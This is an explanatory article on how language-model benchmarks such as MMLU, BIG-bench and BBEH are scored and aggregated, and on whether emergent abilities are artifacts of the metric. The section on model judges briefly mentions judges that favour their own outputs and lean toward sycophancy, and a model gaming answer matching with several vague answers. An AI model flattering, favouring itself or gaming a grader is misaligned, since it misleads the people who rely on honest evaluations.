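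How an answer is extracted can determine a weaker model's score. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 models, including several made for Italian. It uses the current Evaluation Harness but with custom rules for extracting MMLU answers from explanations. It also distinguishes strict extraction, which requires the answer in a fixed format or place, from flexible extraction, which accepts it anywhere in the text.

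One Italian model, LLaMAntino-3, scored 21.2% on MMLU in this test, less than it would have got by guessing. On the four subject areas of MMLU-Redux, a corrected sample of MMLU questions, it scored between 56.9% and 74.3%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical MMLU-Redux scores but got 74.0% on MMLU. Sassella and colleagues conclude that LLaMAntino-3 failed to follow the format required for answers with reasoning. If so, this failure lowered its MMLU score by about 50 points. They describe the MMLU results as using strict extraction in their text but flexible extraction in their results table, so it is unclear which rule produced the 21.2%.

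A score well below chance is a warning sign, because a model that guessed every answer would do better. Kazemi and colleagues noticed several such scores on BBEH. For example, DeepSeek R1 scored 8% on a set of logic puzzles for which guessing would earn 15.4%. They found that in most of these cases the model had failed to solve the problem within the length it could handle and had started producing degenerate text, which left no final answer to extract. Marking these responses wrong is reasonable, but the score then reflects both the ability to solve the puzzles and the ability to finish within that length.

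### BIG-bench's 39 metrics

BIG-bench has two main kinds of task. In multiple-choice tasks, the model gets a point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. In generative tasks, it writes an answer, which a program compares with one or more target answers. Contributors could report several metrics for a task, but each task has a preferred one for its main result. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which examines whether sudden improvements in ability come from the choice of metric, counts 39 preferred metrics across the benchmark.

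The strictest metric is exact string match, which gives a point only if the output is identical to the target. This suits tasks such as unscrambling the letters of a word, where one wrong letter makes the answer a different word. It works poorly for summaries, because two good summaries rarely use the same words. For longer answers, BIG-bench also offers BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with the target, and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to estimate how similar the answer is to the target. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) points out that giving credit for individual words would make no sense in tasks that test whether a model can rearrange or copy words correctly.

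Some other metrics on the list accept a number if it is close enough to the target, and others measure gender bias rather than correctness. A few have names, such as "custom score", that don't indicate how the contributors calculated the score.

The measures vary because the call for tasks was open. Someone who designs a task on social bias knows that the share of correct answers would be the wrong measure, and can choose a suitable one. But this means that scores on different tasks have different meanings. A ROUGE score of 40% does not mean that 40% of the summaries were right, and a bias score may be best at zero. Even among multiple-choice tasks, the same accuracy can represent very different performance. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher model, used 62 BIG-bench tasks with between 2 and 34 options per question. Random guessing would average 50% with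 2 options and about 3% with 34.

BIG-bench's organisers addressed this by rescaling each preferred metric. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives the formula as (raw − low)/(high − low), where "raw" is the model's score and "low" and "high" are the task's lower and upper bounds. The lower bound is often the chance level, but the upper bound can be harder to choose. A perfect score is a natural maximum for logic puzzles, but hardly anyone would reach a perfect ROUGE score on summaries. If contributors set the upper bound too high, even an excellent model will appear mediocre on their task. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), which used 21 BIG-bench tasks, describes 0 as random guessing and 100 as human expert performance.

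Rescaling puts tasks on the same numerical scale but does not make them equally hard. A model that scores 50 on both a chess task and a translation task is halfway between the lower and upper bounds for each, but it is not necessarily equally good at both.

BBH avoids most of these difficulties by including only multiple-choice and exact-match tasks. Its tasks still have different chance levels, which a simpler version of the same formula can correct for.

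### Correcting for guessing

If s is the score and c the chance level, the corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c). Random guessing then scores 0% on average, and a perfect score remains 100%. With two options, a raw score of 62.5% becomes (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 25%. With four options, the same raw score becomes (0.625 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 50%.

| Raw score | Corrected, two options | Corrected, four options | Corrected, ten options |
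|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| 62.5% | 25% | 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 80% | 87% | 89% |

The formula assumes that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is then s = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives (s − c)/(1 − c). But models often have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two will score 50% on average, for a corrected score of 33%, even though it doesn't fully know any of the answers. The corrected score is therefore best read as how far the model has moved from chance toward a perfect score.

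BBH shows why the correction matters. Kazemi and colleagues report that 8 of its 23 tasks are binary and another 5 have at most five options. Guessing therefore scores 50% on the binary tasks and at least 20% on the other five. A model that guessed throughout would average about 22% even if it scored nothing on the remaining ten.

Binary tasks also carry less weight in a raw average than they seem to. Going from guessing to answering perfectly adds 50 points to the score on a binary task, but nearly 100 on a task with an open answer. The correction gives both the same range, so it can change which of two models has the higher BBH average if one is better at the binary tasks and the other at the rest.

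On MMLU, where every question has four options, the correction lowers every score except 100% but doesn't change the ranking. GPT-3's 43.9% becomes about 25%. The correction is useful when averaging tasks with different chance levels. *PoETa v2* (2025), a Portuguese benchmark that uses it, gives the example of a four-option test and a set of open questions. A model that guesses gets 25% on the first and 0% on the second, and its raw average of 12.5% looks like a small amount of ability.

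Researchers apply the correction in slightly different ways. The Gopher team subtracted the chance level c without dividing by 1 − c, so perfect scores still differed between tasks. Qian and colleagues replace negative results with 0, whereas BIG-bench allows them. A model that guesses on many short tasks will score slightly above chance on some and slightly below on others. If the negative results are replaced with 0, nothing offsets the positive ones, so the average comes out above 0.

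### Changing the order of the options

A model that can answer a question should choose the correct option wherever it appears in the list. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models often fail to, though the effect on the overall score ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points.

A model can favor options in certain positions, which affects its score. *Maya a1* (2026) studied a model designed to choose from a list of options. Before further training, it was right 77.1% of the time when the correct option came first and 67.0% when it came last. After training on examples with shuffled options, the figures were 85.3% and 86.9%, so it no longer favored the first position.

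A model's choice can depend on the order of the implausible options as well as on the positions of the plausible ones. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gave models questions with 20 options and found that shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. The paper then left the plausible options in place and shuffled only those to which the model gave almost no probability when it judged them one at a time. This still changed 15.3% of Qwen's answers and 6.0% of Gemma's.

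Other results seem to contradict these. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) shuffled the options in six medical datasets, and the average accuracy of the two models tested changed by less than one percentage point. In one case it went from 66.70% to 67.02%. Both kinds of result can be true, because changes to individual answers can cancel out in the average. If shuffling makes eight right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right on a 100-question test, the score stays the same although 16 results have changed.

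*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) therefore measures worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every order of the options. In the example above, a model with 70 right answers in each order has an average accuracy of 70% but a worst-case accuracy of only 62%. Testing every order is rarely feasible, since ten options can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. Published figures for worst-case accuracy are likely to be too high, because testing more orders can lower the result but not raise it.

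Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that when a GPT model answered MMLU questions in two stages, its answers depended much less on the order of the options, but its accuracy did not change significantly.

*SATA-BENCH* (2025) reports a much bigger effect on scores. Its questions require the model to select every correct option, and an answer is an exact match only if the whole selection is right. When the experimenters shuffled the options, all three models they tested did worse, and Claude 3 Haiku's exact-match score fell by 24 points. Random changes would have partly cancelled out, so a fall this large suggests that the original order was helping. The paper suggests that models pick up habits about position from training data with a fixed answer order.

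### Rewording the prompt, and MMLU-Pro

Wang and colleagues tested models with 24 reasonable prompts. On MMLU, the choice of prompt typically changed a model's score by 4 to 5 points, and in one case by almost 11. On MMLU-Pro, the typical change was about 2 points and the largest was 3.7.

These figures are from 2024, and newer models may be less sensitive to the prompt. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo scored within about 2 points of each other on MMLU at the time, so a different prompt could have reversed their ranking. Their MMLU-Pro scores spanned about 9 points, much more than the difference a change of prompt usually makes.

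The two tests differ in several ways that could account for this. To build MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly. They then added harder science and engineering questions from other sources and had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong options. A review found 2,266 options that were marked as wrong but were correct, and the team attributes most of them to GPT-4 Turbo. After the team deleted these, 83% of the 12,032 questions had ten options, and the average was 9.47.

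MMLU-Pro's additional options reduce the reward for guessing, but guessing explains little of the drop in scores from MMLU. With reasoning, GPT-4o got 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, a gap of 16 points. After correction for guessing, its scores are about 85% and 69%, and the gap is almost the same. Most of the added difficulty must come from the questions and the quality of the wrong options. Longer lists also have a drawback, since *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* found that models become more sensitive to the order of the options as their number grows.

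Using the same prompt for every model makes their scores easier to compare. Developers had been reporting MMLU scores that others could not compare, so Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard that uses the same prompts for every model and publishes every prompt and answer. A single prompt may still suit one model better than another. Qian and colleagues recommend using several prompts for each task, one of the few choices that consistently helped in their experiments.

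### Showing the options without the question

A more drastic test is to hide the question and see how often a model can still pick the correct option. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer from the options alone. Where a benchmark had no separate training questions, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would get 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would get about 10%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 19% and 34%.

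MMLU-Pro was easier to answer without seeing the question than MMLU, even though its questions have more answer options. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to using language models to write the wrong options, which seem to differ in style from the correct ones. Most of MMLU's wrong options came from human examiners, who have long experience of students looking for such clues.

The experiment shows that the clues exist, but not that ordinary models rely on them. Without special training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw the answer options without the questions. A model that can also see the question may not need the clues.

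### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options. In their method, answer matching, the model gets only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, this answer and the correct one, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing.

The first test used difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A rule-based program can check these answers almost perfectly, so other grading methods were compared with it using Scott's pi, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

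| How the answer was graded | Agreement (Scott's pi) |
|---|---|
| Most probable option text, options hidden | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 grades the written answer without the correct one | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches the written answer to the correct one | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 matches the written answer to the correct one | 0.98 |

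In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice score disagreed with the checker, the model got credit for a problem that it could not solve without the options. These questions are marked correctly, but multiple choice tests whether a model can recognise an answer, which is easier than producing one. Most people who use a model need it to produce answers.

Chandak and colleagues then hand-graded 800 written answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The best answer-matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The graders compared each response with the official answer, and most were not experts in these subjects. Their agreement with the models is good evidence that the models can tell whether two answers mean the same thing, but it does not protect against errors in the answer key.

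Without options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested got about 60%. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while several open models fell, including R1-Distill Llama 70B on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues think this may be because companies tune their commercial models for conversation. The method cost no more than multiple choice, since models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

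Answer matching can't replace every multiple-choice test. Many questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", make sense only with their options. Others have several good answers. Restricting the two datasets to questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had only one answer eliminated more than half of the questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics. The scores therefore cover a narrower range of questions than the original tests.

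### Model judges for open-ended tasks

For summaries, translations and advice, there is usually no single correct answer to match, so researchers often use a model judge, which either grades a response or chooses the better of two. Chandak and colleagues found that judging without a correct answer is harder than matching a response to one. On MATH, DeepSeek v3's agreement with the checker was 0.98 when it was given the correct answer and 0.72 when it was not.

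The judges also erred mostly by being too lenient. In more than 80% of their errors on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini accepted responses that people had marked wrong. Chandak and colleagues suggest a link to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. A lenient judge raises scores overall, but it raises them more for a model whose wrong answers are fluent and confident than for one whose wrong answers are obviously confused.

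Earlier research also found self-preference, in which a judge model favours its own responses. This is a particular problem when a company uses its own model to show that its new system is better than a competitor's. Chandak and colleagues found no sign of self-preference in answer matching, and the rankings hardly changed when they switched between three matching models. They did not test deliberate manipulation, such as a model giving several vague answers to increase the chance that one matches.

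Detailed marking instructions can define a judge's task more clearly, and for some tasks a program can replace the judge, for example by running a model's code. When a judge chooses between two responses, researchers also have reason to show it the pair in both orders, because the order may affect its choice, as it did for the models choosing from lists in the shuffling experiments. Some developers avoid judges by having people vote for the response they prefer, but voting has different problems.

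### Scoring errors in exam-based and crowdsourced benchmarks

MMLU has one format and one chance level, so most of its scoring errors come from how researchers run it. These errors can be large, as LLaMA-65B's 15-point drop shows, but they are fairly easy to find. Anyone who doubts a score can rerun the questions with another program or prompt and see whether the score changes. Comparing models that one group tested in the same way is much more reliable than comparing scores from different papers.

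BIG-bench has the same problems with prompts and extraction rules, and others that repeating the test will not reveal. If a contributor chose a metric that rewards the wrong thing, or an unrealistic upper bound, every run will contain the same mistake, so the score can be perfectly reliable and still have poor construct validity. Finding such mistakes requires examining the tasks one by one, since an average over 204 tasks gives little indication of which are flawed. BBH's restriction to simple metrics removed many of these risks but also excluded the tasks that such metrics could not score.

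HLE has many contributors but only two question formats, multiple choice and short answer. A model grades the short answers by comparing them with the key, and Chandak and colleagues' results suggest that this method is now very accurate. Errors in the key are therefore probably a bigger problem for short-answer questions than errors by the grader.

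## Whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring rule

Language models improve gradually on many tests as they get larger, but on others they score no better than guessing until, at some size, their scores jump. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps reflect a real change in the models or only how their answers are scored. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from BIG-bench and MMLU.

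### Reports of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. The survey measures size by the computation used in training and by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

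Many of the examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" are BIG-bench tasks. One tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did until they reached about 68 billion. Wei and colleagues found similar jumps in unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

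MMLU showed the same pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3. The models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the model with 175 billion scored 43.9%. The Gopher and Chinchilla models also stayed near 25% up to about 10 billion parameters, while the largest model in each family scored far higher.

The size at which an ability appears depends on how developers train the model. UnifiedQA, which its developers trained on other sets of questions, scored 48.9% on MMLU with only 11 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, although larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

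The dispute matters in practice because, if abilities can appear without warning, developers can learn little from tests on small models about what a larger one will be able to do, including any dangerous abilities.

### How exact match can turn steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose a model gets each token of an L-token answer right with probability p. An exact match needs all L tokens to be right, which happens with probability of about p^L. The table shows the result for five-token answers.

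| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The model makes one fewer mistake per answer in each row than in the row above, so it is improving at a constant rate. But its exact-match score rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues start from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, the loss is −log p, so p = exp(−loss). Many experiments have found that the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law, so they write it as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. Exact-match accuracy is then about exp(−(N/c)^α)^L, which stays near zero for small models and rises steeply later, even though the loss falls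 smoothly throughout.

The formula p^L assumes that getting one token right has no bearing on whether the next is right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but use it as an approximation. When a model adds two numbers, for example, a forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. When mistakes cluster in the same answers, more answers are completely right than p^L predicts, and the curve is less steep. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, exact match equals p and the metric adds no jump.

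Multiple choice can produce a jump in a different way. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit. If models pass 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size, accuracy rises suddenly.

Small tests and gaps between model sizes can also make steady improvement look sudden. A model with a true exact-match rate of 0.2% will most likely get none of 100 questions right, just like a model with no ability. Because GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, we cannot tell from its MMLU scores whether ability jumped or climbed steadily over that range.

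### Scoring the same answers with a different metric

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the answers had four or five digits. The team then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to get the correct answer. If each digit is a token, writing 12845 instead of 12345 gives a distance of 1. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

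The researchers also generated more test questions. The larger test showed that even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. For these two tasks, there is strong evidence that the jump came from the metric and the small number of test questions.

For BIG-bench, the team used Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities. Only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence on this list, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

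The 92% figure is suggestive, but its weight as evidence depends on how many BIG-bench tasks used the two metrics. If most did, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The figure also records only which metric was in use when each jump appeared. It doesn't show that the other 8% of jumps survived a change of metric, though Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) seem to assume this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

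Rescoring is a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump and replaced accuracy with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. In the two-option example, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 improves the Brier score only from 0.52 to 0.48.

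Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps deliberately. They trained image-recognition networks whose accuracy rose steadily with size, then gave credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. Under this rule, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly as their size increased. The experiment shows that a metric can produce a sudden jump, but it does not show what caused any particular jump in a language model. The researchers say explicitly that they do not rule out emergent abilities.

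### Jumps that remain with partial credit

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric as an explanation in 2022, and found evidence for and against it. On six BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers fell as the model grew, even while its scores stayed near chance, so the usual metrics missed progress among the smaller models. But on three tasks with written answers, the jump appeared under every metric BIG-bench provided, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit.

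This objection is weaker than it seems, because a metric can give partial credit without being proportional to the number of mistakes. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, one version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. The metric can therefore still cause part of a jump in ROUGE scores. Token edit distance would have been a better test for these three tasks.

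A stronger objection is that on multiple-choice tests, a continuous metric can improve even though a model has become no better at telling right options from wrong ones. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* with two models that ignore the question. One always gives option A a probability of 1. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. The other gives every option a probability of 0.25 and always scores 0.75. The second model's score is twice as good, but the model is no better at identifying the right answer. A model does better than guessing only if its Brier score is below 0.75.

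Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 question sets. They compared scores with pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark and two versions of the GSM8K word problems), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size. For the two exam benchmarks, the team also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. With 0.75 as the Brier score for guessing, both measures showed the same turning point.

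The team also reinterpreted the LaMDA results, arguing that only the largest model beat chance on the four tasks for which Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted Brier scores. This argument depends on a guess that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, so it is less convincing than the new experiments.

The two groups are partly discussing different things, because Schaeffer and colleagues define emergence as a change that is both sharp and unpredictable, while Du and colleagues found that performance climbs gradually after the turning point. Du and colleagues' results are good evidence that models can stay at chance for a long time and then start to improve, which no extension of the flat part would predict, but they are not evidence of a sudden leap. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training data and their way of dividing text into tokens.

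Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues reached a similar view of multiple choice in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), although Schaeffer was also the lead author of the 2023 paper. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each gets the point. If it instead gives one wrong option the remaining 0.6, it does not. Accuracy therefore depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options as well as how much it gives the right one, and so does the Brier score.

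The team measured this effect with five families of models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the correct answer among all possible text had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. The share fell to about 40% when the team considered only the probability of the correct option relative to the other options. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability. Using a continuous metric, as the 2023 paper proposed, is therefore not enough for multiple-choice tests.

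### Differences between training runs

Most charts of emergence show one model of each size. But two models with the same design and data can turn out differently, because training begins from random values. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add long numbers, with 200 random starting points for each size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average over the models rose more smoothly. A chart with one model per size can therefore show a jump or a gradual rise depending partly on luck.

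They found a similar split on MMLU. They replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, with random values and retrained 80 copies on news articles and MMLU training questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the others scored 25% or more. The two groups remained distinct when measured by loss, so the accuracy metric had not created them. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better.

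The experiment is quite different from ordinary training, since the team damaged finished models and only partly repaired them. But it suggests that some of the jump on MMLU comes from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Lieberum and colleagues' results for Chinchilla also suggest this, since the letter score understated the 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge, as a Brier score based on the letters would have.

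Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps within individual training runs. They used small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten random starting points for each size. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training and then rose abruptly between two saved versions of the model. Larger models usually learned the task earlier, but the timing varied from run to run.

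The team then examined the models' attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. When it copied certain patterns from the version just after the jump into the version just before it, the earlier version recovered most of the missing performance. This is better evidence of a real change than the shape of any curve, because the intervention identifies what the model had learned. But the tasks were very simple and mostly tested with a single prompt, so we can infer little from them about a broad exam such as MMLU.

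In their November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They regard it as an open question which of the others reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Even a real jump in behaviour can have a gradual cause. In some small models that learn arithmetic, the mechanism for solving new problems develops gradually while the model still relies on memorised answers, and performance on new problems jumps only once that mechanism takes over.

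### Many metrics or one

BIG-bench made these jumps easier to investigate because many tasks had more than one metric and LaMDA's outputs were available, so outsiders could score the same answers in another way. But about 200 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give up to 80,000 combinations, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some may look emergent by chance. A researcher who reports only the most striking curves will exaggerate how common jumps are.

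MMLU uses the same metric for every subject, which prevents this kind of selection and means that differences in metric cannot explain why one subject shows a jump and another does not. But if accuracy distorts progress, it does so in all 57 subjects, and averaging their scores does not remove the distortion. A score of 25% could come from a model without the relevant knowledge, one that gives the right options slightly less probability than the options it picks, or one that cannot match its answers to letters. Distinguishing these cases requires the probabilities of the options or another way of asking the questions.

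*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks before anyone claims that an ability is emergent, including using a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt, and looking for changes inside the model that precede the jump. Based on the multiple-choice results, another check is to compare any continuous score with what a model would get by ignoring the question.

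Exact match is still a useful metric for someone who needs a correct sum, since an answer with four of its five digits right is of little use to them. For that person, a rise from 3% to 59% is a real gain even if the underlying skill improved steadily. Token edit distance is more informative for a researcher who wants to know whether a small model is making progress. Benchmark organisers can report both if they keep the models' full answers.

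## How task scores are combined into one number, and how precise it is

After a program has marked every answer, a benchmark's organisers combine thousands of marks into one score. They have to decide how much each task counts, and this choice can determine which model comes first. Other questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score, and a simple formula can estimate by how much.

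### Sampling error

Suppose a model can correctly answer a share p of all questions of a certain kind, and a test contains n of them chosen at random. The model's score will typically differ from p by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time, the score falls within two standard errors of p.

| Test | Questions | Standard error at 50% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
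| MMLU | 14,079 | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| BBEH | 4,520 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| HLE | 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| One BBEH task | 200 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| The smallest MMLU subjects | 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, so MMLU's overall score is precise, but its scores for individual subjects, which have far fewer questions, are not. In college chemistry, for example, GPT-3 scored 26% on 100 questions, with a standard error of about 4.4 points. That is about what guessing would produce, but a model that could answer a third of such questions might well have got the same score.

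BBEH has a smaller version, BBEH Mini, with 20 randomly chosen questions from each task. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 27.0% of these 460 questions correctly, compared with 23.9% of the full set. The standard error for 460 questions is about 2 points, so the random choice of questions could plausibly explain the 3.1-point gap.

When two models take the same test, an easy set of questions raises both scores, so it is better to compare the models question by question. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, Model A scores 81% and Model B 79%. Treating the two scores as independent gives the 2-point lead a standard error of 1.8 points. But if A alone was right on 60 questions, B alone was right on 40, and they had the same result on the rest, the standard error of the lead is about 1.0 point, and the evidence that A is better is much stronger. This calculation requires each model's result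 on every question, which a table of overall scores does not provide.

The formula leaves out errors unrelated to the choice of questions, such as those caused by a wrong answer key or an unlucky prompt. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) compared many prompt templates on MMLU and found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best of the tested models whichever template it used. But within a single subject, a typical model scored about 10 points higher with its best template than with its worst. Averaging over MMLU's 57 subjects hides most of this variation. Anyone comparing models on one subject, such as virology, has to allow for both the prompt and the small number of questions.

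### Questions that share a source or template

The formula assumes that a model's results on different questions are independent, but many questions are related. Most of MMLU's virology questions seem to come from one textbook, so a model that has learned that book well will tend to do well on all of them. In BBEH's Shuffled Objects task, one question lists seven dancers and their partners, describes a long series of swaps, and asks who ends up with whom. Questions of this type all depend on tracking swaps reliably, so a model will tend to solve most of them or fail most of them.

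Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. If questions come in groups of k, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two questions in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For a 200-question task made from 20 templates with ten questions each, a correlation of 0.3 gives a factor of about 1.9, which raises the standard error at 50% accuracy from 3.5 to 6.8 points. If a model always gets either all or none of a template's questions right, the task effectively has only 20 independent questions, and the standard error is 11 points.

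DeepSeek R1's result on another BBEH task, Temporal Sequences, shows how the simple formula can mislead. The task asks for meeting times that suit several people's calendars, and R1 got all 200 questions wrong. At 0% accuracy, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Even if the questions were unrelated, a model that could solve 1.5% of them would have about a 5% chance of missing all 200. If R1 failed because it ran out of space to finish its answers, which Kazemi and colleagues found to be the usual cause of below-chance scores on BBEH, the 200 wrong answers are mostly repeated evidence of that one problem.

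### Four ways to combine task scores

A benchmark's overall score can be a micro average, the share of all questions that a model gets right. Subjects with more questions then have more influence. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), a study of how small changes to a test affect rankings, scores MMLU this way, over 14,042 questions by its count. The overall score can also be a macro average, the mean of the task scores, which gives every task equal weight.

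Neither micro nor macro averaging weights tasks by their importance. A micro average weights each MMLU subject by its number of questions, which depends partly on how many practice questions the students who compiled the benchmark could find online. A macro average weights every subject equally, so how much a field counts depends on how the organisers divided the material. Psychology, for example, counts twice because it has two exams.

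Equal weights can also lose much of the precision of a large test. Suppose a benchmark has one task with 100 questions and another with 10,000, and a model scores 50% on both. The standard error is 0.5 points for the micro average but 2.5 points for the macro average, the same as for a single test with 400 questions. This matters for BIG-bench, whose tasks vary greatly in size.

The harmonic mean is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores. One very low score lowers it sharply, however high the others are. For scores of 90, 90 and 5, the harmonic mean is 3/(1/90 + 1/90 + 1/5), or 13.5, while the arithmetic mean is 61.7.

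A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models, across all tasks, in which it ranks higher, regardless of the size of the scores. The table compares a model that scores 90, 90 and 5 with one that scores 60 on all three tasks. For the micro average, the first two tasks are assumed to have 100 questions each and the third 800.

| Method | Model A (90, 90, 5) | Model B (60, 60, 60) | Higher |
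|---|---|---|---|
| Micro average | 22.0 | 60.0 | B |
| Macro average | 61.7 | 60.0 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 13.5 | 60.0 | B |
| Win rate | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | A |

Someone who needs one model for all three kinds of work has good reason to choose B, but A is the better choice if a different model can do the third kind. No averaging method can determine which model to choose unless the intended use is specified.

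Win rates work even when tasks use different metrics, because they need only the order of the models on each task, but they treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 50. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024), which proposes a way to pool many benchmarks, identifies mixed metrics as one of two main obstacles to combining results. The other is that researchers often test different models on different questions.

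### BBEH's scores of 9.8% and 23.9%

Kazemi and colleagues report two different but correct accuracies on BBEH for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best general-purpose model (meaning one without special training for long reasoning). The abstract of their paper gives 9.8%, and the introduction gives 23.9%.

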